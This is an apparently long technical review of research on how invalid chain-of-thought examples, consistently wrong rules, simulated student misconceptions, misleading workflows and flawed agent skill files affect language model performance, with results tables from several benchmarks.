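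Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested seven models using real mistakes made by weaker models instead of artificial errors. On average, the models did better when shown wrong and right answers together than when shown only right ones. Adding an explanation of each mistake made the results slightly worse. The gain was small for Llama 3 70B, a strong model, which went from 91.8% to 93.3% on GSM8K, and some other models did not improve. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, fell from 63.1% to 60.5%.

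### Recognising the task

The leading explanation for these results is that worked examples mostly show the model the task and how to set out the answer, and that the model then solves the problem with skills it gained in training. Wang and colleagues proposed this for their invalid examples. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had already reached a related view, that the steps show the model what to write more than how to solve the problem.

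If this is right, invalid steps should do little harm on familiar tasks, and less as models improve. The GSM8K results fit this prediction. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the most informative pair, because Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training that included arithmetic and factual questions with chains of thought. Invalid reasoning lowered PaLM's score by 5.2 points but did not lower Flan-PaLM's. Flan-PaLM still scored 64.5% when the examples had irrelevant numbers and wording. On Bamboogle, invalid reasoning lowered its score from 56.9 to 52.8, but the test has only 125 questions, so the drop could easily be chance.

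If this explanation is right, a model should also do nearly as well with no examples when something else prompts it to reason. In tests by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 30.4% on GSM8K with the question alone, 64.1% with "Let's think step by step" added, and 64.7% with handwritten worked examples. The examples therefore contributed almost nothing beyond getting the model to reason, so there was little benefit for invalid steps to remove. Telling the model that it "must think more steps" raised accuracy to 76.1%, again without examples. Longer worked examples may therefore help mainly by making the model write more.

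The examples did help on a less familiar task, joining the last letters of several words, where accuracy was 69% with the instruction alone and 75% with handwritten examples.

The sports result also fits this explanation, since the errors there obscured the task. The 9 points that text-davinci-002 lost on GSM8K are harder to explain. Perhaps the nonsensical steps made the task less clear, or perhaps the model did learn some method from the valid ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

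Wang and colleagues suggest that resistance to invalid examples could serve as a rough measure of what a model already knows about a task. But if resistance is the only evidence that the model knows the task, using that knowledge to explain the resistance is circular. Flan-PaLM avoids this problem because its training is a separate reason to think it knew the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also point out a disadvantage of the model relying on what it had learned in training more than on the examples. It would have failed if someone had wanted it to write invalid steps.

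### Models since 2024

Experiments on newer models suggest that good examples now matter even less in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, researchers garbled the examples for three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 by replacing half or all of the words with "XXX" or shuffling them, and in most cases accuracy barely changed. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still reasoned better with intact examples than with none.

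Garbled text contains no false step to copy, so a test that uses it is weaker evidence than one that uses invalid logic. The test also doesn't show that models ignore their examples, although the researchers suggest it does. Examples affected which GSM8K problems Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, even though the total barely changed. The model got 182 wrong with eight examples and 183 wrong with none, but only 91 of the problems were the same.

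Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer replication in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, using Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. In examples for GSM8K, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, but kept the final answers correct. This made little difference with four or five examples, as in 2022, but accuracy fell by about half with 40. The same happened on date questions when they shifted the dates by 30 days.

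The early finding may therefore hold only for short prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested only three examples per task and asked whether more examples would do more harm. But these swaps are also the same in every example, so 40 of them may teach the model a rule that 40 unrelated mistakes would not.

Even valid examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and put them in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6–16% compared with none, and three reduced it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were smaller.

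The researchers attribute part of the loss in accuracy to models copying steps from examples that looked similar to the new question. Models also failed to adapt a method to a new problem. One example solved its problem by ruling out adjacent pairs, while the new question, about choosing chairs in a row, ruled out only choosing three consecutive chairs. The model wrongly ruled out choosing any two adjacent chairs. Removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer recovered only some of the lost accuracy, so at least some of the harm probably arose during the reasoning.

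It is more useful to compare invalid examples with the no-guidance baseline when valid examples don't help a reasoning model, since there is no benefit to preserve. No direct test of invalid examples on such models seems to have been published yet. The copying suggests that invalid examples could do more harm than the 2022 results imply, at least when an example closely resembles the question.

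## Wrong rules taught consistently

The invalid examples that did little harm in 2022 mostly contained a different mistake each time, so they did not teach one consistent wrong rule. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, from November 2022, includes a test of examples in which every step contains the same mistake, and these did much more harm.

### The same error in every step

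The researchers taught column addition to OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with three worked examples: 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. Each solution is far more detailed than a textbook's. It writes both numbers as lists of digits. Then, for each column, it takes the last digit of each number, adds them to the carry, compares the total with 10, writes down the remainder and calculates the new carry. In the first column of 128 + 367, for example, 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so the remainder 5 goes into the answer and the new carry is (15 − 5)/10 = 1. Each step also copies out the remaining digits, so the model always works on the last one.

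With this prompt, the model got about 96% of 2,000 sums right. Some of the answers had 19 digits, although no answer in the examples had more than five. When the examples gave only answers, accuracy fell as the sums got longer.

The flawed prompts changed a single digit in the addition line, replacing the second number's 7 with a 6 to give 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. The rest of the text was unchanged, including the total of 15, the carry and the correct final answer of 495, so the original prompt is a close control. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained this error, and to almost zero when every step did.

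The model almost never repaired the error or silently bypassed it, even though it could already do short sums. The researchers conclude that it followed the prompt's algorithm rather than just imitating the format. They also found that with the correct prompt, every correct answer came with correct intermediate steps.

It is less clear what the model did with the wrong digit. The examples contradict themselves, because 8 + 6 + 0 is not 15. A model that reproduced the pattern perfectly would write the wrong digit, then the right total, and still answer correctly. A model that lowered each digit of the second number by one and then added properly would turn 128 + 367 into 128 + 256 and answer 384. Near-zero accuracy rules out perfect imitation, but it doesn't show whether the model was adding the wrong digits or failing in some other way. Counting answers like 384 would help distinguish these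 two possibilities.

The rigid layout may partly explain why the model didn't revert to its own method. A terser layout with no errors also led to extremely low accuracy. The researchers suggest that it was regimented enough to move the model away from memorised solutions, but not clear enough to convey the rule. The model's prior knowledge still affected how it interpreted the instructions. In a mostly symbolic version of the prompt, accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the keywords "Len" and "Max" with "Str" and "Min", which normally refer to other operations.

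### How much evidence a wrong rule needs

A short calculation shows why an error in every step could matter so much more than the same error in a few. It is only an illustration, not a measured mechanism. Suppose a reader of the prompt starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its author intends the wrong rule, and assumes that the author slips in 5% of steps. If the author intends the wrong rule, a step will have the wrong form 95% of the time. If the author intends the right rule, it will have the wrong form 5% of the time. Each wrong step therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each right step divides them by 19. After w wrong steps and r right ones,

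odds that the wrong rule is intended = (1/99) × 19^(w − r).

Two wrong steps on their own raise the odds of the wrong rule to 361/99, or about 3.6 to 1. If the same two steps appear alongside six right ones, the odds are about 1 to 13 million, so the reader would dismiss them as slips. The calculation assumes that the wrong steps all point to the same rule. Unrelated mistakes would each support a different rule, and none of those rules would become much more likely.

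Real models discount a minority of errors much less thoroughly. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small open models tasks that required inferring a rule from the examples. In one task, the rule was the arithmetic operation used in the examples. When a single example used a different operation, such as multiplication instead of addition, accuracy on this task fell by as much as 58 percentage points. The average loss across this task and a second one with invented words was 16 points. Accuracy fell even with seven correct examples and one corrupted one, although the corrupted example should have had practically no effect according to the calculation.

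The models often copied the corrupted operation, which appeared in 81% of the Qwen3-4B answers that changed from right to wrong and 71% of those from Llama 3.2 3B. The harm also depended on the corrupted example's position in the list, which a careful reader would ignore. Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the models' internal activity. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, improved performance by more than 10%.

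*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) compared 14 models with ideal learners that update their odds in this way. The models scored between 0.09 and 0.43 on the study's measure of how strongly a learner responds to three anomalous examples. An ideal learner would score above 0.80 even if it initially gave the richer set of rules a probability of only 0.5%. The models also changed their predictions for inputs that the new rule didn't cover. The odds calculation may therefore predict the direction of the effect, but it doesn't predict its size.

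### Noisy steps in base-9 arithmetic

The starting odds should also depend on how familiar the task is from training. If they were 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 99, a single wrong step would raise them to almost 5 to 1. Ordinary addition is so common in training data that a model assigns high probability to its usual rules. Addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, is much rarer. In the base-9 sum 86 + 57, the last digits give 6 + 7 = 13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so the last digit of the answer is 4 and the carry is 1. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, or one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154. Ordinary addition gives 143. The model has to learn from the examples when to carry, and its training provides little else to check them against.

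Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, included this task in NoRa, a set of 26,391 questions that tests how models handle bad steps in worked examples. They kept the correct steps and answers and inserted extra sentences between them. Some of these sentences were true but irrelevant, such as a remark about the Earth's five oceans after a column whose digit is 5. Others were inaccurate, such as "5 + 9 = 14" in the solution for 86 + 57, right after the step that gives the digit 5.

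The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo with three examples. The table shows its accuracy with no examples, with clean examples, and with examples at the highest of three noise levels.

| Task | No examples | Clean steps | Irrelevant steps added | Inaccurate steps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Turning commands into action codes | 8.8% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
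| The same with longer commands | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relationships | 40.0% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

Across all tasks and noise levels, irrelevant steps reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 percentage points, and inaccurate steps reduced it by 2.2 to 40.4. The largest loss was in base 9, where inaccurate steps removed the whole benefit of the examples, although they made up only 6 of the 14 steps in each one.

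Other models were vulnerable too. Google's Gemini Pro scored 88.0% on base-9 addition with clean examples, but its score fell by 66.8 points when the examples contained a medium level of inaccurate steps. These models date from 2023 and early 2024. A current model that can add in base 9 unaided would presumably lose much less.

It is debatable whether the inserted arithmetic teaches a wrong rule. "5 + 9 = 14" is true in ordinary arithmetic, which the solution itself uses to add each column before converting to base 9, so the sentence is more pointless than false. But similar sentences appear repeatedly, so a model could learn to insert extra sums and then use their results. That would fit the effect of adding more examples. Going from one example to three raised accuracy from 24.8% to 46.4% with clean steps but lowered it from 11.3% to 6.0% with the noisiest inaccurate steps.

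When Zhou and colleagues instead paired error-free steps with the wrong questions, the model still scored 34.5% in base 9. The mismatched steps did show the right method.

Familiarity with the task protected GPT-3.5 less on the family questions, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is. It solved 40% of them without examples, but only 28.3% when given examples with the noisiest inaccurate steps. Because it already had some skill at the task, good examples added little, but bad ones still lowered its accuracy.

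Asking the model to review its own answers didn't reliably help, and with clean base-9 examples it reduced accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3%. Zhou and colleagues propose supplying one clean example and having the model rewrite each noisy one to match it. The method discards any rewrite that changes the example's answer, puts the rest in the prompt, samples several solutions to the new question and takes the most common answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 17.8 points across the noisy conditions. In the worst base-9 condition, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 48.4%.

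Voting without rewriting the examples reached only 7.5% in that condition. A simpler method that used the clean example without rewriting the noisy ones reached 30.7%, so a single reliable example accounts for much of the gain. The rewriting method depends on the examples having correct answers. If a wrong rule also changed the answers, the filter would discard the rewrites that corrected them.

### Wrong rules as an assignment

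Sometimes the user wants the model to follow a wrong rule, for example to play a pupil with a misconception so that teachers can practise on it. Research on such misconceptions goes back to BUGGY, a system Brown and Burton described in 1978, which represents a pupil's errors as small changes to a correct procedure. Brown and Van Lehn reported in 1980 that BUGGY and a successor had analysed the work of thousands of students and helped build an extensive catalogue of systematic subtraction errors.

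Brown and colleagues thought that pupils were remarkably good at following procedures but often followed the wrong ones. Language models seem to have nearly the opposite problem. In the MalruleLib tests, models applied a described misconception less than a third of the time on average. Scores ranged from 6.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 53.9% for the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with long thinking. The version without long thinking scored 30.6%.

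Chen and colleagues also tried teaching the misconception through a single worked mistake. In one case, a pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by taking the square root of each term separately. The model must then predict the straight-line distance the same pupil would give to a point 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The pupil's rule gives 11 blocks, while the true distance is about 8.5.

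When the new problem took a different form, as here, the models predicted 40.5% of the pupils' answers, or 46.5% if they had also seen the pupil's steps. When it took the same form, they predicted 56.1% without the steps and 64.6% with them. An example therefore seems to convey a wrong rule better than a description does, even though a single wrong answer can be consistent with several rules. The comparison is rough because the tests with examples used a somewhat different mix of problems.

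Chen and colleagues suggest that a description leaves the model to decide exactly where the wrong operation applies, while an example shows it. This agrees with the result for addition, where an error that the prompt demonstrated but never stated ruined performance. Following a wrong rule can even be easier than solving the problem. When gpt-oss-120b saw the steps, it predicted 81.5% of the pupils' answers on problems of the same form, but it solved only 65.0% of problems correctly.

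Newer models do much better on an easier version of the task. Yeltekin and Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short Python program does. The questions covered 30 documented misconceptions, and the models had to choose each answer as if they held the relevant one. For example, one program checks whether a list is non-empty and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and the program prints "safe". A student who believes that Python always evaluates both checks would expect an error.

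| Model | Misconception's answer | Correct answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.7% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-coder 30B | 45.0% | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.7% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 55.0% | 36.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 55.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 7B | 53.4% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

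These scores are not comparable with those from MalruleLib, because here the wrong answer was always among the options, while in MalruleLib models had to work it out themselves. Half of the questions were true or false, and on these a model that could identify the correct answer only had to pick the other one. The high scores show that the best models can identify the answer a misconception implies and will choose it, but not that they can carry out a wrong procedure over many steps.

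### Drifting back to the correct method

In the programming results, most of the answers that didn't match the misconception were correct. True-or-false questions exaggerate this because they have no third option, and some of the weakest model's correct answers may be guesses. But Qwen3-coder solved 96.7% of the questions when asked for the right answer, so guessing probably doesn't explain its 53.3%. Yeltekin and Bauer read its reasoning and found that it began by assuming the misconception, then abandoned it partway through and tried to solve the problem.

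Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to training on large amounts of correct code. The comparison between Qwen3 and Qwen3-coder supports their explanation, but the Qwen2.5 models don't show a consistent pattern. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model followed the misconception more often than its general counterpart.

A model that has adopted a misconception may also abandon it later in the conversation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then sent one of three kinds of feedback from a teacher. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback only pointed out that the answer was wrong. A student with a stable misconception should change to the correct answer mainly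 after targeted feedback, so the researchers calculated

selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2,

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback.

The scores were close to zero. On problems from MalruleLib, gpt-oss-120b switched to the correct answer in 96% of cases after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Llama 3.1 8B was more selective, with corresponding rates of 73%, 68% and 59%, but it was worse at mathematics. The models that corrected themselves most often after generic feedback were generally the least selective. Telling a model to consider whether the feedback was relevant to its reasoning made little difference.

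In one case, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with long thinking received feedback about the wrong misconception but still corrected its answer. It explained that absolute values cannot be negative, a point that appeared only in the targeted feedback, which it had not received. It had evidently repaired the mistake by solving the problem again, not by using the teacher's advice.

The test is demanding partly because the prompt included the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model may not have had a clear rule to keep applying. To address this, Do and colleagues had models first write out the reasoning behind the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent account that matched the misconception, then abandoned it just as readily after feedback. The test is also demanding because a real pupil who hears that an answer is wrong might recheck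 it and find the mistake, so a perfect score would not necessarily be realistic. Even so, few teachers would expect more than 90% of pupils to correct themselves after advice about a different problem.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can make a model hold on to a wrong rule more firmly. Do and colleagues trained two small models on simulated replies that accepted targeted feedback but otherwise kept the wrong answer, questioned the teacher or expressed confusion. On the MalruleLib problems, the selective flip score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were smaller on a set of real multiple-choice questions, at 0.250 and 0.090. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the score, usually raised it further. Models trained on one set also became more selective on the other.

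But a model can learn a wrong rule too broadly. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve 16 types of linear equation with at least 90% accuracy, then fine-tuned each model on a single misconception. One misconception was to multiply only the second term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 4) into 2x + 12 instead of 6x + 12. The models learned to reproduce the error, but they also became worse at equations where the misconception didn't apply. Mixing in correct examples largely restored their accuracy without weakening the misconception, even with one correct example for every four wrong ones.

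Training on ten misconceptions at once did not cause this damage. Accuracy on ordinary solving rose from 93% to 98% as the models saw more examples of each misconception. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between several errors helps a model separate wrong reasoning from right. However, learning the misconceptions took a lot of data. With 80 examples of each, the models reproduced only one of the ten at least 90% of the time.

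The models needed the written steps to learn the misconceptions reliably. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. For the bracket error, 400 examples with steps were enough for a model to reproduce it 90% of the time, while the rate with answers only stayed below 1%.

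## Misleading workflows and skill files

A misconception covers a whole class of problems, so a model has to work out how it applies to a particular question. A workflow leaves less to work out because its author writes the steps for the task at hand. Workflows are also a common way to guide agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Thinking Outside the Box*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces Box²-Bench, a benchmark that measures how much models gain from good workflows and lose from bad ones.

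### How the bad workflows go wrong

In the main test, every task has a good workflow and a bad one, each with eight steps. A partial workflow contains only the first four steps of the good one, and a mixed workflow follows those with the last four steps of the bad one. The models also attempt each task with no workflow.

The decisive error in a bad workflow comes at step 5. For a mathematics problem, step 1 restates the question accurately, and steps 2 to 4 may set up a plausible but unsuitable approach. Step 5 makes a structural mistake, such as using the wrong boundary or applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Steps 6 to 8 build on the mistake and check the result only against the mistaken interpretation. For the other tasks, the first four steps are generic preparation, such as looking through the code.

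Wang and colleagues hid the error this way because a capable model might spot a blatant one and reject the workflow at once. They excluded simple arithmetic slips and mistakes that cancel out before the answer. The scores therefore measure how models handle well-disguised errors, which probably do more harm than careless ones.

One problem is to count the permutations of the numbers 1 to 6 whose order divides 6. A permutation's order is the fewest times one must apply it to return every number to its original place. The mixed workflow starts with the right condition, then switches to permutations whose order equals 6. This leaves out the permutations of order 1, 2 and 3, and changes the answer from 396 to 240.

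A Qwen model wrote the workflows from the public description of each task, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. The good workflow had to be useful, and the bad one had to be plausible and executable, with an identifiable error that would affect the result. Neither could reveal the answer, and the bad second half had to make sense after the good first half. Wang and colleagues revised the workflows that fell short, then gave every tested model the same final text. They did not have people check the workflows blind, so a few may be mislabelled. Because a language model wrote the errors, they may also differ from the mistakes people make.

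The benchmark compares the scores S in the five conditions through four differences:

- Δuse = S_good − S_none, the gain from a good workflow.
- Δbad = S_bad − S_none, the effect of a bad workflow.
- Δstop = S_partial − S_good, the effect of good guidance stopping halfway.
- Δswitch = S_mixed − S_partial, the effect of bad guidance in the second half compared with none.

### Results by model and task

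The main test covers mathematics, software changes, facts that are hard to find on the web, and office-style tasks such as updating records and sending notifications.

| Task | Model | None | Good | Bad | Partial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| | GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 56.7% |
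| Software | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| | GLM 5.2 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Web search | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| | GLM 5.2 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Office tasks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | 80.3% | 65.6% | 84.8% | 77.4% |
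| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 83.6% | 70.4% |
| | GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Bad workflows lowered the score in all twelve pairs of model and task, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Good workflows raised it in eight pairs, made no difference in three, and lowered it for Gemini on software.

Each kind of task has only 30 items, so one item is worth 3.3 points. On mathematics, Gemini solved 23 problems alone, 25 with the good workflows and 10 with the bad ones. DeepSeek also solved 23 alone, but 24 with the good workflows and 20 with the bad ones. Gemini's drop of 13 problems is very unlikely to be chance, but DeepSeek's drop of three could easily be. Even if only three of DeepSeek's results changed, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time by luck. The comparison still suggests that two models with the same unaided score can differ greatly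 in how much a bad workflow harms them.

Most of the other results are no more certain than DeepSeek's, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. If bad workflows made no difference, the chance of all twelve scores falling would be less than 1 in 4,000. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the three models received the same workflows and their results are not independent.

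The two largest losses, by Gemini and GLM, were both in mathematics. Coding and search agents receive error messages and web pages that may contradict the workflow, which could explain the difference, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Some models also scored so low without a workflow that their scores could not fall much. In web search, GLM found only four of the 30 answers without a workflow and three with a bad one.

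Tests of smaller Qwen models suggest that more capable models are no less vulnerable to bad workflows. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with 500 test tasks, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters succeeded on 20.8%, 25.2% and 28.6% of tasks unaided. With bad workflows, they succeeded on 15.2%, 15.4% and 17.2%. The largest model's success rate fell the most, by 11.4 percentage points, and its lead over the smallest shrank from 7.8 points to 2.0.

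These results are only success rates, so they don't show how much of the harm came from copying.

### Missing guidance and wrong guidance

The partial and mixed workflows differ only after step 4, so comparing them separates the effect of wrong guidance from that of missing guidance. Averaged over the twelve pairs, stopping halfway lowered the score by only 0.1 points compared with the full good workflow. Continuing with bad steps lowered it by a further 9.9 points, and the mixed workflow did worse than the partial one in ten pairs. GLM, for example, scored 80.0% on mathematics with the full good workflow, 83.3% with half of it, and 56.7% when the second half was wrong. The length of the workflow can't explain the drop, because the full good workflow also has eight steps.

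On the office tasks, however, all three models did slightly better with the mixed workflow than with none, so the good first half made up for the bad second half. Scores also depended on when the bad steps began. On WebShop, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% with no workflow, 15.4% when every step was bad, 27.8% when the first two steps were good, and 37.0% when the first six were good.

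An incomplete workflow seems fairly harmless if it ends early and the remaining steps are clear to the model. A gap in the middle may be different, but Box²-Bench doesn't test this because its reviewer rejected bad workflows whose only fault was an omission.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested such gaps using four models and 497 real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the fix. They found that a plan missing the reproduction or validation phase could do more harm than having no plan. GPT-5 mini, for instance, did only slightly worse without a plan but much worse with one that omitted validation.

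The models seem to have treated the shortened plan as complete. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a coding model, reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The size of the harm is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the larger drops, but without the reproduction phase it wrote its commands in the wrong format on 349 bugs, which has little to do with whether it could fill in the missing phase.

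Models did not always follow a flawed plan. When Liu and colleagues moved the reproduction phase after the patch, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 tended to follow the new order, and it fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, a negligible difference.

### Training on bad workflows

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to resist bad workflows while still using good ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, using only bad workflows. They first fine-tuned each model to produce a correct solution when given a problem with a bad workflow. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding, whether or not it followed the workflow.

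| Task | Training | None | Good | Bad | Δuse | Δbad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| | Both stages | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% | +6.7 | −16.7 |
| WebShop | None | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% | +10.4 | −9.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| | Both stages | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% | +2.8 | −1.2 |

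On AIME, fine-tuning cut the loss caused by bad workflows from 20.0 to 6.7 points, but it also removed the gain from good ones. This is a predictable risk of the method because the training data contains no good workflows, so a model that ignores every workflow fits the data as well as one that rejects only the bad ones. Reinforcement learning restored half of the gain, but the loss rose to 16.7 points.

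By that measure, the final model was barely more robust than the untrained one. It still scored 10 points higher with bad workflows, mainly because its unaided score had also risen. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Training another copy on the same solutions without the workflows would show how much.

AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem, even though Wang and colleagues made the scores steadier by taking the most common answer from eight attempts at each. The WebShop results are more reliable and more encouraging. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loss from bad workflows, and the score with good workflows fell by only 2 points. Most of the apparent decline in Δuse came from the higher unaided score.

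Training also made the AIME model better at handling workflows that went wrong partway through. Before training, it scored 14.4 points lower with the mixed workflows than with the partial ones. This gap fell to 4.4 points after fine-tuning and disappeared after both training stages. In 16 attempts each at the permutation problem, the untrained model was right once, the fine-tuned model 8 times and the fully trained model every time. In one attempt, the untrained model identified the inconsistency but still followed the bad steps.

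To test whether this resistance carried over to other kinds of advice, Wang and colleagues had four copies of a model discuss AIME problems. They ran 150 discussions with each version of the model and counted how often a copy changed its answer under another's influence. The untrained copies corrected two wrong answers and abandoned two right ones. After fine-tuning, they corrected 11 and abandoned one, and after both training stages they corrected five and abandoned three. The overall success rate rose from 18.0% to 22.7%, then fell to 18.7%.

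The WebShop model also answered questions about a stored archive, with either no memory note, a short correct one, or a short one containing one false detail. The model could search the archive to check the note. Without a note, the untrained model was right 21.1% of the time. A correct note raised this to 95.6%, and a false one lowered it to 10.0%. Fine-tuning raised the score with false notes to 14.4%, and after both training stages it was 13.3%. These gains amount to only three or four answers out of 90, so they are weak evidence that the resistance transfers. Whenever the model answered correctly despite a false note, it had searched the archive first.

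### Flaws in real skills

Many agents now load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with scripts and reference files. Like a workflow, a skill gives an agent steps to follow, but it usually covers a type of task rather than a single case. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, examined 575 skills and found that about two thirds contained at least one inconsistency, such as documentation that describes a feature the code doesn't have.

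They then built 49 tasks around real inconsistencies and compared three conditions: no skill, the original skill, and the original with only the inconsistency repaired. Each score is the average share of automatic checks the agent's work passed.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
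| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

Here the models did much better with a flawed skill than with none, presumably because the rest of each skill was useful. The flaws did harm only relative to the repaired skills, and that harm was almost negligible for DeepSeek. All three models nearly always read the skill, so they differed mainly in what they did after reading it. The agent's work failed a check related to the flaw, but passed it with the repaired skill, in 30% of Haiku's runs, 24% of Qwen's and 12% of DeepSeek's. Chance accounts for some of these cases. Qwen also scored lower on 14 of the 49 tasks after the repair, which the repair is unlikely to have caused.

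Missing features caused 41 of these 97 failures, more than any other source. The agents still succeeded in 13 of the 18 cases where the documentation and the code plainly contradicted each other. As with the shortened plans, a gap is probably harder to notice when the instructions look complete.

An incorrect rule can remove the benefit of a skill. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compares pairs of skills on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The skills in each pair had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23.0% of the time without skills, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. The 3-point drop below the baseline is too small to mean much with so few tasks.

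### How skills cause failures

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of runs by Claude Opus 4.6 to find out how skills cause harm. Both runs in a pair had the same task, tools and automatic tests, but one used the skill under examination and the other used either no skill or a different skill for a similar purpose. If only the first run failed, the researchers treated the skill as a possible cause. They then read the records of both runs and discarded ambiguous cases and duplicates, which left 125 failures.

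| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent relied on software or settings that the test did not share | 13 |
| The agent spent too long on the prescribed procedure to finish | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

One task was to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent with the skill divided by GDP but did not multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. In another task, the agent had to make several settings adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example covered the other settings but not the model, and the agent also left out the model setting.

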